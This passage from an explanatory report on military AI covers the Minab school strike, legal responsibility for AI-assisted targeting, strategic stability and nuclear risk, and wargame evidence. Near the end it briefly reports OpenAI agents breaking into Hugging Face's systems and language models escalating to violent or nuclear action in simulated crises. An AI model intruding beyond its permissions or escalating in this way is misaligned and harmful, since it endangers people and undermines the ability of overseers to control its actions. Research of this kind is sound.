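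The Pentagon's own report was nearly complete for months, but officials planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Its release since then has not been publicly confirmed. Most of what outsiders know of it comes from anonymous officials, who told Bloomberg that the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database, as NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* recounts. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which the administration had cut, reviewed the target. Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency",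 according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

### What is known about AI's role

Central Command used the Maven Smart System to prepare targets for the campaign. Officials told Bloomberg that investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes of the strike, because some staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to Bloomberg, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

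The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that none of this shows an AI system deciding to attack a school. It isn't known whether Maven proposed or ranked the site, whether a language model processed any information about it, or how long anyone spent reviewing it. Claude was part of Maven at the time and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, but that doesn't establish that the school was among them. Amodei acknowledged in June that Anthropic doesn't know whether the armed forces used Claude in connection with the strike.

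An error like this can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because US databases still listed the embassy at its old address. If the officials' account of Minab is right, AI mattered because people trusted it to do a check it may not have been designed to do.

### The state

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, according to articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Everything a state's armed forces do on duty is attributable to it, even when a soldier exceeds orders. The same reasoning should cover an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, since the forces chose to use it. A state can therefore be responsible for an unlawful strike on a school even if nobody identifies the guilty officer or proves that anyone meant to hit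 the school.

Proving a breach is harder. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must treat a school as civilian if in doubt. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A government could reply that its forces made an honest and reasonable mistake, which many military lawyers would not regard as a breach. That reply is weak for Minab because murals, signs and a playground had been visible for years.

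An agent would make a breach harder to prove. Whether a check was feasible depends on what the staff could have known. That depends in turn on which sources the agent opened or ignored and which warnings it displayed, and the state that carried out the attack holds the logs of this activity.

Victims may also receive no compensation even when responsibility is established. Speakers at the UN Human Rights Council called for reparations, such as rebuilding schools, according to the Geneva Centre's *Urgent Debate on the Protection of Children and Education Institutions* (2026). But the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and American law bars claims against the government for harm caused by combat. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million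 to China for the building, by agreement rather than court order.

### The operator, the commander and the approving official

An operator commits a war crime only with a guilty state of mind, and courts differ on what that means. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who believed that the school was a barracks would lack both. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also convicted people who had attacked civilians recklessly, and the fact-finding mission's conclusion on Minab follows that broader view. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so an American court martial is the more likely venue. It can punish dereliction of duty, which may require only negligence.

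When an agent supplies the evidence, the operator can sincerely say that the screen showed a military site. A prosecutor then has to prove that the operator had some reason to doubt it, such as a warning about the age of the data. The alerts that CNN's sources describe could help prove this if records show who saw them.

A commander can be prosecuted for giving an unlawful order or for crimes by subordinates. To convict a commander for subordinates' crimes, a prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. An AI agent can't count as a subordinate under this rule, because software can't commit a crime. If everyone in the headquarters acted in good faith on the agent's mistake, there may be no crime by a subordinate. The prosecutor would then have to rely on the commander's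 own choices, such as leaving reviewers twenty seconds per target after learning that the data were unreliable.

Even without AI, prosecutions for mistaken strikes are rare. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody had attacked the hospital intentionally.

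The official who approved the system is further from the strike, and approving a poor system is not itself a war crime. A prosecutor would need to show that the official knowingly assisted a crime or neglected a specific duty, for instance by ignoring test results. The strike may come years after the approval, and the agent's underlying model may have been replaced several times by then. Signed approvals and Article 36 reviews record what officials knew about a weapon, but targeting software may not go through either.

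### The company and its engineers

The International Criminal Court can try individuals, such as engineers, but not companies. Some national courts can try both. Under the ICC's statute, a person is liable for assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and selling a product that someone later misuses falls well short of that.

Victims would have to prove less in a civil suit. They would need to show that the product was defective, or that the company was careless or failed to warn of a known danger, and that this caused the harm. With an agentic system, the main difficulty is proving causation. One company's model may have misread a report that another company's platform retrieved from the government's database, after an officer had told the agent to hurry. Each party can blame another, as Palantir did when it attributed the underlying data to others. If Palantir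 never promised that Maven would catch old data, the software may not have been defective, and the question would be whether the company knew that users believed Maven would catch it.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would leave some harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument for this "responsibility gap" has four steps:

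1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the maker or the user has that control.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows, so at some point neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of its actions.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in 2007:

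1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. For a death caused by an autonomous weapon, the candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmer isn't responsible for choices that nobody could predict, especially after warning the buyer about this.
4. The commander isn't responsible for choices that the order to deploy the weapon didn't determine.
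5. The machine isn't responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Using such weapons is therefore unjust.

The state remains legally responsible whatever the machine does, so victims have a party to claim against. But this doesn't answer Sparrow, who wants a person who deserves blame, because compensation paid by taxpayers doesn't identify one.

The fourth premise in Sparrow's argument is easier to attack. A man who fires through a closed door doesn't know whom he will hit, but we still blame him for the risk he took. Likewise, a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near a town is reckless, even if no one could have foreseen which house it would strike. This reasoning doesn't apply to a weapon that passed thorough tests and then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect. Most people would call that an accident, as they would if a missile's fin jammed. Sparrow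 can object that a missile doesn't choose its target, but it isn't obvious why that difference should make an unforeseeable failure an injustice.

Armed forces can also assign duties in advance. They could require a named officer to check the date of every image and reject any target whose latest image is more than a year old. An officer who skipped the check would be at fault whether or not they could have predicted what the software would do. At Minab, where the imagery was reportedly seven years old, such a rule would have stopped the strike if followed.

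These replies mostly close the responsibility gap in principle, at least for current agents, which act under permissions that somebody granted. Proving who is responsible is much harder. The reported failures behind the Minab strike span seven years and involve analysts, database managers, planners and the officials who cut the civilian-harm teams. Each of them might have made a mistake too small for a criminal conviction.

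Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, but not the company, although accident investigators also faulted Uber's safety practices.

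When a military reviewer has twenty seconds to approve a target, automation bias makes a mistake more likely, and the reviewer may be blamed for it because their name is on the approval. Assigning duties in advance makes this problem worse if the officer lacks the time, information or authority to carry them out. Investigators should therefore ask who set the pace of work as well as who approved the target.

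### Why companies are hard to sue in the United States

In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after his aircraft crashed off the coast of Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outward and water pressure had held it shut. The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in the case, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects a military supplier from liability for a design defect if three conditions hold:

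- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat performance, and that this choice belongs to the government. It also reasoned that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government.

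This defence is harder to apply to an AI model than to a hatch, because nobody can write a precise specification of how a model will rank a particular building. Families could argue that the government never approved the behaviour that killed their relatives, especially if the developer trained the model mainly for civilian customers. The supplier would answer that the government tested the model, knew it made mistakes and accepted it anyway. It is unclear how courts would apply the test to a frontier model.

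The government's immunity for combat gives contractors a second protection. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives and others sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It concluded that Congress did not want American courts to hold the government or its weapons makers liable for combat. Relatives of the Minab victims would face the same argument. Contractors can also claim a share of the government's immunity for work that it validly authorised, but this protection is weaker when they exceed their instructions.

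The state secrets privilege can end a case even where neither defence applies. It lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, and a judge may dismiss the case if it can't continue without that evidence. In 2010 an appeals court did so in a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that former prisoners accused of helping the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. In a case about Maven, the logs showing who relied on which output would probably be secret.

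### Al Shimari v. CACI

Three Iraqis won a verdict against the military contractor CACI but have since lost it. CACI supplied interrogators to the American-run Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where guards and interrogators abused detainees in 2003 and 2004. Former detainees sued the company in 2008 on 20 grounds. After 16 years and five appeals, only conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment remained, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*. In 2024 a jury awarded each of the three remaining plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, a total of $42 million.

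The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict on 12 March 2026 by two votes to one. A law firm concluded in an analysis published by Chambers that contractors could no longer count on sharing the government's immunity and would have to prove that the government had specifically authorised their conduct.

That ruling lasted less than six months. Both claims depended on the Alien Tort Statute, an 18th-century law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over some violations of international law. *4th Circ. Reverses $42M Abu Ghraib Verdict Against CACI* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court decided in June, in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, that courts can't create a private right to sue under that statute. The Iraqis argued that an exception remained for wrongs resembling piracy, because CACI, like pirates, had sought profit, acted cruelly and operated without a government's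 authority and beyond the reach of any foreign government. The appeals court had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March. But on 28 August it rejected the argument and dismissed the claims, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I*.

The dismissal concerns who may sue under the statute and does not clear CACI of what the jury found. The jury was persuaded by evidence that the contractor's own staff had conspired in abuse at the place where it happened. An AI company would come closest to this if one of its engineers worked in a headquarters and helped select targets the engineer knew were civilian. A developer that had delivered a model a year earlier and couldn't see how the customer used it would be much further from that situation. Foreign victims would now need another legal basis, such as a state's negligence law, and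 would face the defences from *Boyle* and *Koohi*.

### The Montreux Document

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) led the negotiation of the Montreux Document, which 17 states, including the United States, China and Iraq, endorsed in 2008. It restates the existing duties of states that hire private military and security companies, states where those companies work, and states where they are based. It also recommends practices such as vetting companies, training their staff and writing respect for the laws of war into contracts. It isn't binding and creates no court or right to compensation.

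The document covers any business that provides military or security services, whatever it calls itself, and lists operating and maintaining weapons systems among those services. It therefore covers a company whose staff fly or maintain drones in a war zone, but may not cover one that only licenses a model from abroad. Its most useful rule for military AI is that a state keeps its own obligations when it hires a company, so the Defense Department would still have a duty to verify targets if it left the check to a supplier's software.

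### When company staff and data centres become targets

Working for an army can expose a company to attack. The laws of war treat people and objects separately. Company employees are civilians, and an enemy may attack them only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act is direct participation only if it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or protected people and property, causes that harm directly, and is intended to support one side against the other. The United States takes a somewhat broader view of direct participation.

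A building is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker must still take precautions and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with that advantage.

| Person or object | Lawful target? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trains a general-purpose model at home | No | Many further steps separate the work from any attack |
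| Engineer who prepares targeting data for a particular strike | Probably, during that work | The work is part of the attack |
| Engineer who repairs payroll software in a headquarters | No, but an attack on the headquarters may lawfully put them at risk | The building is military, the engineer is not |
| Data centre that runs targeting software | Yes, if the attack brings a definite advantage and the civilian harm isn't excessive | Its use contributes to military action |
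| Data centre that serves only banks and hospitals | No | A military contract elsewhere in the company doesn't change its use |

The Iran war made this a practical problem. In early March Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a nearby strike had damaged another of its sites, in Bahrain. Iran's Fars news agency linked the Bahrain attack to Amazon's support for the American military. Later that month Tasnim, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, listed offices and data centres in the region as possible targets, including those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

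Amazon's status as a Pentagon supplier is not enough to justify those attacks. Iran would have needed good reason to believe that each centre was supporting military operations at the time, and no public evidence establishes that. Even if a centre was supporting them, Iran would have had to weigh the harm to civilians who relied on the same servers. An attacker can rarely tell which customer's data a building holds, and cloud software can move work between buildings within minutes.

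States also have a duty to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. A government that runs targeting software in a commercial data centre puts the centre's technicians and civilian customers at risk, often without their knowledge. Separate military data centres would reduce that risk, though they would cost more and give the enemy a clearer target.

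## Why might such systems make war between states more likely, or less?

Military AI could make war between states more likely if it rewards the side that attacks first, or if it hurries leaders into decisions before they understand what is happening. It could make war less likely if it gives leaders better warning or makes a surprise attack harder. Strategists worked out the basic ideas in the 1950s for nuclear bombers and missiles, and much of the debate about AI still relies on them.

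### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability consists of crisis stability, the lack of incentives to strike first in a crisis, and arms-race stability, the lack of incentives to build up forces. An American arms negotiator quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area* defined both parts in terms of nuclear weapons alone. The United States and the Soviet Union also limited strategic stability to nuclear strikes in a 1990 joint statement, according to Troitskiy (2021).

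*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses a broader meaning of "strategic stability" that covers conventional war too. In this sense, a relationship between states is stable if war breaks out only when a government deliberately chooses it, so stability doesn't guarantee peace. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), traces the word to physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance. In a crisis, the disturbance might be a false alarm or a stray drone.

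### The fear of being struck first

Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined how two sides that both prefer peace might still attack each other. His example was a householder and a burglar, both with guns, who meet at night. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be happy to let him, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Each becomes more afraid when he realises that the other is afraid too.

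A small model shows how much fear it takes to start a war. Suppose a country that stays at peace loses nothing. Striking first costs it *a*, because some enemy weapons survive and hit back. Being struck first costs *b*, and if both sides strike at once, each loses *c*. The government thinks there is a chance *p* that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting then has an expected cost of *pb*, and striking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*. Striking is cheaper when

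*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

The table shows how this threshold moves when the costs change.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | Striking pays if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 60 | 50 per cent |
| AI makes a first strike more effective | 20 | 100 | 60 | 33 per cent |
| Defences reduce the damage from a surprise attack | 40 | 70 | 60 | 80 per cent |
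| The same defences also stop most of the enemy's retaliation | 10 | 70 | 60 | 50 per cent |
| The enemy gains nothing by striking first | 40 | 60 | 60 | 100 per cent, so never |

A government that puts the chance of attack at 40 per cent would wait in the first situation and strike in the second, although it wants peace equally in both. Its rival can do the same calculation. When the rival sees that the threshold has fallen, it has more reason to expect an attack and to consider striking first.

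Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the American research institute RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk". The simpler version in his *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) includes no separate loss for the case where both sides strike, and the threshold is *a*/*b*. He applied it to a proposal to put American missiles at unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have added a lot to an American first strike but little to retaliation, because a Soviet attack could easily have destroyed them. Moscow would have had more to fear from waiting, so its critical risk would have fallen. A targeting platform that runs in a few known data centres could have the same effect, since it strengthens its owner's attack but might not survive an enemy's.

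The model leaves out allies, accidents and officers who act without orders. No government can measure *p*, and real leaders can also call the enemy, move their forces or wait for better information. The model also assumes that a government loses nothing by staying at peace, but one that expects to lose a province without a fight may attack even if it does not fear being struck.

Governments also sometimes create danger on purpose. In 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons to raise the risk for Moscow in a crisis over Berlin (Gavin 2026, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*).

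### Less time to decide, or more

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a limited conventional war, and AI cuts the time one of them needs to find and strike a target from a day to minutes. The other begins to fear that it will lose its headquarters or its nuclear weapons before its leaders can meet. So it gives local commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, or prepares to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack. A false alarm or a frightened officer could then start a nuclear war. Horowitz adds that people under time pressure tend to rely on intuition instead of careful thought.

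He also raises the good objection that nuclear states already plan for a rapid conventional defeat, so a faster war need not change what they do. But this is less reassuring when conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, as they do with many satellites and communications networks. Trinkunas and Lin's *Introduction* (2026) to a collection of essays on new military technology warns that a state could mistake an attack on such equipment for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. For example, an AI agent might rank a radar highly as a target because it guides air-defence missiles, without accounting for the radar's role in warning of nuclear attack.

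Speed can also help leaders. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and officers need ten minutes to confirm the launch, leaders have 15 minutes to decide. Software that cuts the confirmation to four minutes gives them 21. They benefit only if they use the extra time to question the warning, but their staff may instead expect an answer sooner. Trinkunas and Lin expect new technologies to shorten crises and flood leaders with data, but accept that AI could also help leaders pick out the information that matters.

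### When opposing systems meet

Two automatic systems can each work as intended and still produce a bad result together. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same book about flies. The first seller's program set its price slightly below the second's, and the second seller's program set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices, until one copy was listed at more than $23 million.

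Autonomous systems could start a confrontation at sea that neither navy ordered. One navy's patrol drone might follow any vessel that comes within five kilometres, while a rival's drone boat jams anything that follows it. If the patrol drone classifies the jamming as an attack and calls for armed support, officers on each side will see only a hostile act by the other.

Armed forces can prevent much of this by requiring a person's approval before a drone jams anything or calls for support. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading automatically when prices move too sharply, but nobody can impose a halt on two rival navies the way an exchange can on all its traders. The danger is mostly hypothetical for now, because few autonomous armed systems meet an opponent outside a war.

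### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States protect their retaliatory weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them in submarines and on mobile launchers. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining both methods. According to a talk with the same title, more accurate weapons make hardening less useful, and better sensors make hiding more difficult.

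AI could add to the risk of nuclear use by combining data from satellites, drones and undersea sensors quickly enough to track nuclear launchers as they move. A state that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early. Lieber and Press warned in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that deterring nuclear use during conventional wars would be much harder than most analysts thought.

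The main objection is that an attacker must destroy the launchers as well as find them. Horowitz points out that it would have to follow all of them at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons, and hit them before they moved. A launcher travelling at 40 km/h covers 10 km in 15 minutes. Underwater drones have little power and can barely communicate, so following submarines would take advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

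An attacker would also need near-perfect results. If it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances are independent, it will destroy all 50 only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Even at 99 per cent each, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. A chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes a school of thought which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well, because few leaders would risk losing a city at those odds.

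These arguments are good reasons to doubt that a disarming attack would succeed, but they may not reassure the state that fears one. Its leaders can't inspect the enemy's AI tracking software, so they may plan for the worst and put their missiles on higher alert, which could weaken stability even if the software never finds a submarine.

### Cheaper force and fewer soldiers at risk

A government that sends drones instead of pilots risks fewer of its own people, which could make it readier to attack. Leaders who expect no casualties face fewer questions at home, so they may approve raids they once would have thought too dangerous. Each raid gives the enemy another reason to retaliate and may kill more people than planned. In the model, using drones lowers *a*. If *a* falls to zero, so does the threshold, and a government may attack even when it doesn't fear being attacked.

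But losing soldiers may not be the main restraint on a government. Drones don't protect its cities or oil terminals from retaliation, and Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous casualties.

Uncrewed systems can also make a clash easier to stop. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American aircraft nearby. The lack of a crew probably made Iran more willing to fire and the United States less willing to respond. One incident can't show which effect is usually stronger. People were flying this drone remotely, but the same reasoning would apply to an autonomous one.

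### Stronger defences

AI-guided guns and interceptors could make a surprise attack less likely to succeed. The attacker then gains less from striking first, and the defender is at less risk if it waits when a warning is unclear. This is why the threshold rises to 80 per cent in the third row of the table.

Defences can also help an attacker. A state with a good missile shield could destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and shoot down the few that remained. In his foreword, Schelling recalls that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, persuaded Soviet leaders of this danger, and that the argument became the basis for a treaty limiting missile defences. In the table's fourth row, the shield reduces the harm an attacker would suffer from striking first so much that its stabilising effect disappears.

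How defences affect the risk of war depends largely on what they protect. Ellsberg favoured measures that helped weapons survive an attack without making a first strike much more effective. By that standard, short-range gun turrets around an air base are more stabilising than a shield over the whole country, because they protect the means of retaliation but do little to protect the country's cities if it starts a war.

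### Racing to field AI

Arms-race stability is harder to maintain with software than with missiles. A satellite can photograph a new missile silo, but it can't show how good an enemy's targeting agent is. Each government may therefore assume the worst and field its own systems before testing them properly. Its rival sees this and hurries too, leaving both with systems that are more likely to fail in a crisis.

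Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. If progress is slow, armed forces will probably judge the technology unready, and if progress is very fast, developers may fix the faults before they cause much harm. He also argues that armed forces want weapons that work and often distrust new ones. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better designs were available.

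The Pentagon's January strategy is evidence that such caution can't be relied on, because it treats delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. But the strategy applies mainly to planning, intelligence and conventional operations, and armed forces may be more careful with nuclear weapons.

### AI in nuclear command

All the mechanisms described so far can begin with conventional forces. Lohn and Geist (2018) argued in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a nuclear weapon. Using AI within nuclear command adds other risks, which depend on whether it detects attacks, advises leaders, passes on orders or carries the weapons.

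False warnings of attack are an old problem. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear at the fence of a base in Minnesota set off alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signaling that war had begun. An officer noticed the mistake before nuclear-armed fighters took off.

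Better software could reduce such errors, but there are too few real nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers have to use simulations. Even with better software, nearly every alarm would be false, because real attacks are so rare. A system that checks the sky once a minute makes about 526,000 checks a year. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, there will be one roughly every two years. If the error rate were ten times lower, there would be one every 19 years, but an officer might be much more inclined to believe an alarm after 19 quiet years.

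The Soviet Union came closest to automating retaliation with a system called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to most, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Such a system can discourage an attack on a country's leaders, because killing them wouldn't prevent retaliation, but it also removes people who might notice a mistake from the decision to retaliate.

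Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, that could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years, though experts disagree about how close it is to deployment. Drones like this might help a country with few nuclear weapons keep some of them safe from attack. But nobody would be on board to make a judgement in a crisis, and most governments want tight control over nuclear weapons.

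Horowitz expects countries that trust their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to avoid dangerous automation of their nuclear forces, while those that feel vulnerable, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, may find it more tempting. Autocrats may also prefer machines to officers who might disobey an order to launch. If he is right, conventional military AI could indirectly make nuclear command more dangerous, because a country that fears AI can find its launchers has more reason to automate its response.

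Since 2022, American policy has required human involvement in every action critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. In 2024, China and the United States agreed that people must control nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Defense Department, although some work continues, for instance on cybersecurity.

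Requiring people to make nuclear launch decisions leaves open what AI may tell them. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the department to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate. That seems reasonable for peacetime research. But in a crisis, a president with a few minutes to decide could hardly check the model's reasoning, and some language models have escalated in simulated crises.

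### Reasons to expect a small effect

Wars usually start over territory, power or the survival of a government, and AI changes none of these. Gavin argues that early theorists of stability paid too much attention to weapons because they had a simplistic view of how past wars began. Trinkunas and Lin observe that drones, cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles have not led to nuclear escalation in Ukraine. They suggest that new weapons may even give leaders alternatives to nuclear ones, but think it is too early to be sure.

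Horowitz thinks even weak empirical claims about how AI will affect nuclear stability are hard to make, because armed forces are only beginning to use AI. He expects the effect to change over time as people first trust a new system too much, then trust it too little after accidents, and eventually learn what it can do. If he is right, the average effect over several decades could be small even if the first few years are dangerous.

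### What private firms add

Theories of strategic stability usually assume that governments control their own weapons. When a company runs part of a military system, it can change the military balance during a crisis. Suppose a country's drones depend on a foreign company's satellites, and the company announces that it will end service on Friday. The country then has a reason to attack before Friday, and its enemy has a reason to wait until after. A company's refusal to provide service can also prevent escalation, which is how Musk defended his decision not to extend Starlink to Crimea. In either case, both governments have to guess what the company will do as well as what their opponent will do. A country can reduce this problem by running a company's software on its own computers, but it can't easily launch its own satellites.

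Rivals may also mistake a company's actions for a government's. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had entered a Chinese military network instead, officers in Beijing would have seen an attack from an American company that supplies the Pentagon. OpenAI might have needed days to work out what had happened, and Beijing might not have believed the explanation. Governments usually take time to investigate cyberattacks, so a single intrusion is unlikely to start a war. An intrusion during a military stand-off would be more dangerous because it could look like preparation for a strike.

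A third risk comes from many allies buying the same product. Suppose three allies each have a warning system that gives a false alarm in one crisis out of 100. If the systems fail independently, all three will be wrong together only once in a million crises. If they use the same faulty model on similar data, all three could be wrong together as often as once in 100. Each ally's leaders would think the other two had confirmed the attack, when all three warnings came from the same error. An advantage of a shared model is that one correction can fix it for everyone, if someone finds the fault before a crisis. Allies could check one another's warnings better by using different models and sensors for warning, even if they share software for everything else.

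## What do wargames and experiments show about escalation?

There is almost no real-world record of how AI agents affect a crisis between nuclear-armed states, so most of the evidence comes from wargames, in which players act as commanders or leaders in an invented crisis. Some researchers use human players to learn how officials might react to uncrewed and autonomous weapons. Others have language models play the leaders, which mainly tests how the models behave.

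### Games with human players

In the wargame behind RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players on both sides commanded forces that included autonomous systems. They could choose how much autonomy to give these systems and used the settings to show resolve. The speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

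Changing a weapon's autonomy settings is a poor way to signal a rival, who can see a warship leave port but not its crew switching the guns to automatic. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially those meant to calm a crisis. It calls its study exploratory, and a single game can show that fast systems may escalate by accident but not how often they would.

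*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) came closer to a controlled experiment. Lin-Greenberg gave groups of national security professionals the same crisis, in which an opponent shoots down an American military aircraft. He told randomly chosen groups that the aircraft had a crew and the others that it was a drone. Each group then planned a response. He repeated the games with different participants and checked the results in survey experiments with military officers. Groups that had lost a drone escalated less, as he reported in War on the Rocks, a defence publication.

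Lin-Greenberg had predicted this for two reasons. A government that loses only a drone has less need to destroy the weapons that shot it down. Its leaders are also less likely to be angry, and anger makes people accept greater risks.

The groups' scenarios differed only in whether the aircraft had a crew, so that probably caused the difference in their responses. But the games began with the shootdown, so they don't measure whether drones make shootdowns more common. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Lin-Greenberg argues in a later book that governments use drones more readily in disputes and retaliate less when they lose them. If drones tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each one spreads, the expected number that spread would still rise by half. The games also provide little evidence about responses to a drone that attacks someone by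 mistake, which could provoke much more anger than the loss of a machine.

### Shootdowns in 2015 and 2019

Two real incidents resemble Lin-Greenberg's experiment. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into Turkish airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is useful because both incidents involved the same two governments. But Russia may also have reacted more strongly to the loss of the jet because it was the second aircraft it had lost in two months.

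In June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million. *Ladder theory part I* (The World, 2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump gave this view some support when he said that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". He still came close to a retaliatory strike, so the absence of a crew did not guarantee restraint.

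### The first tests of language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation early in the games. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action, sometimes with little warning.

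*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive than the experts. How aggressive they were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state their actions.

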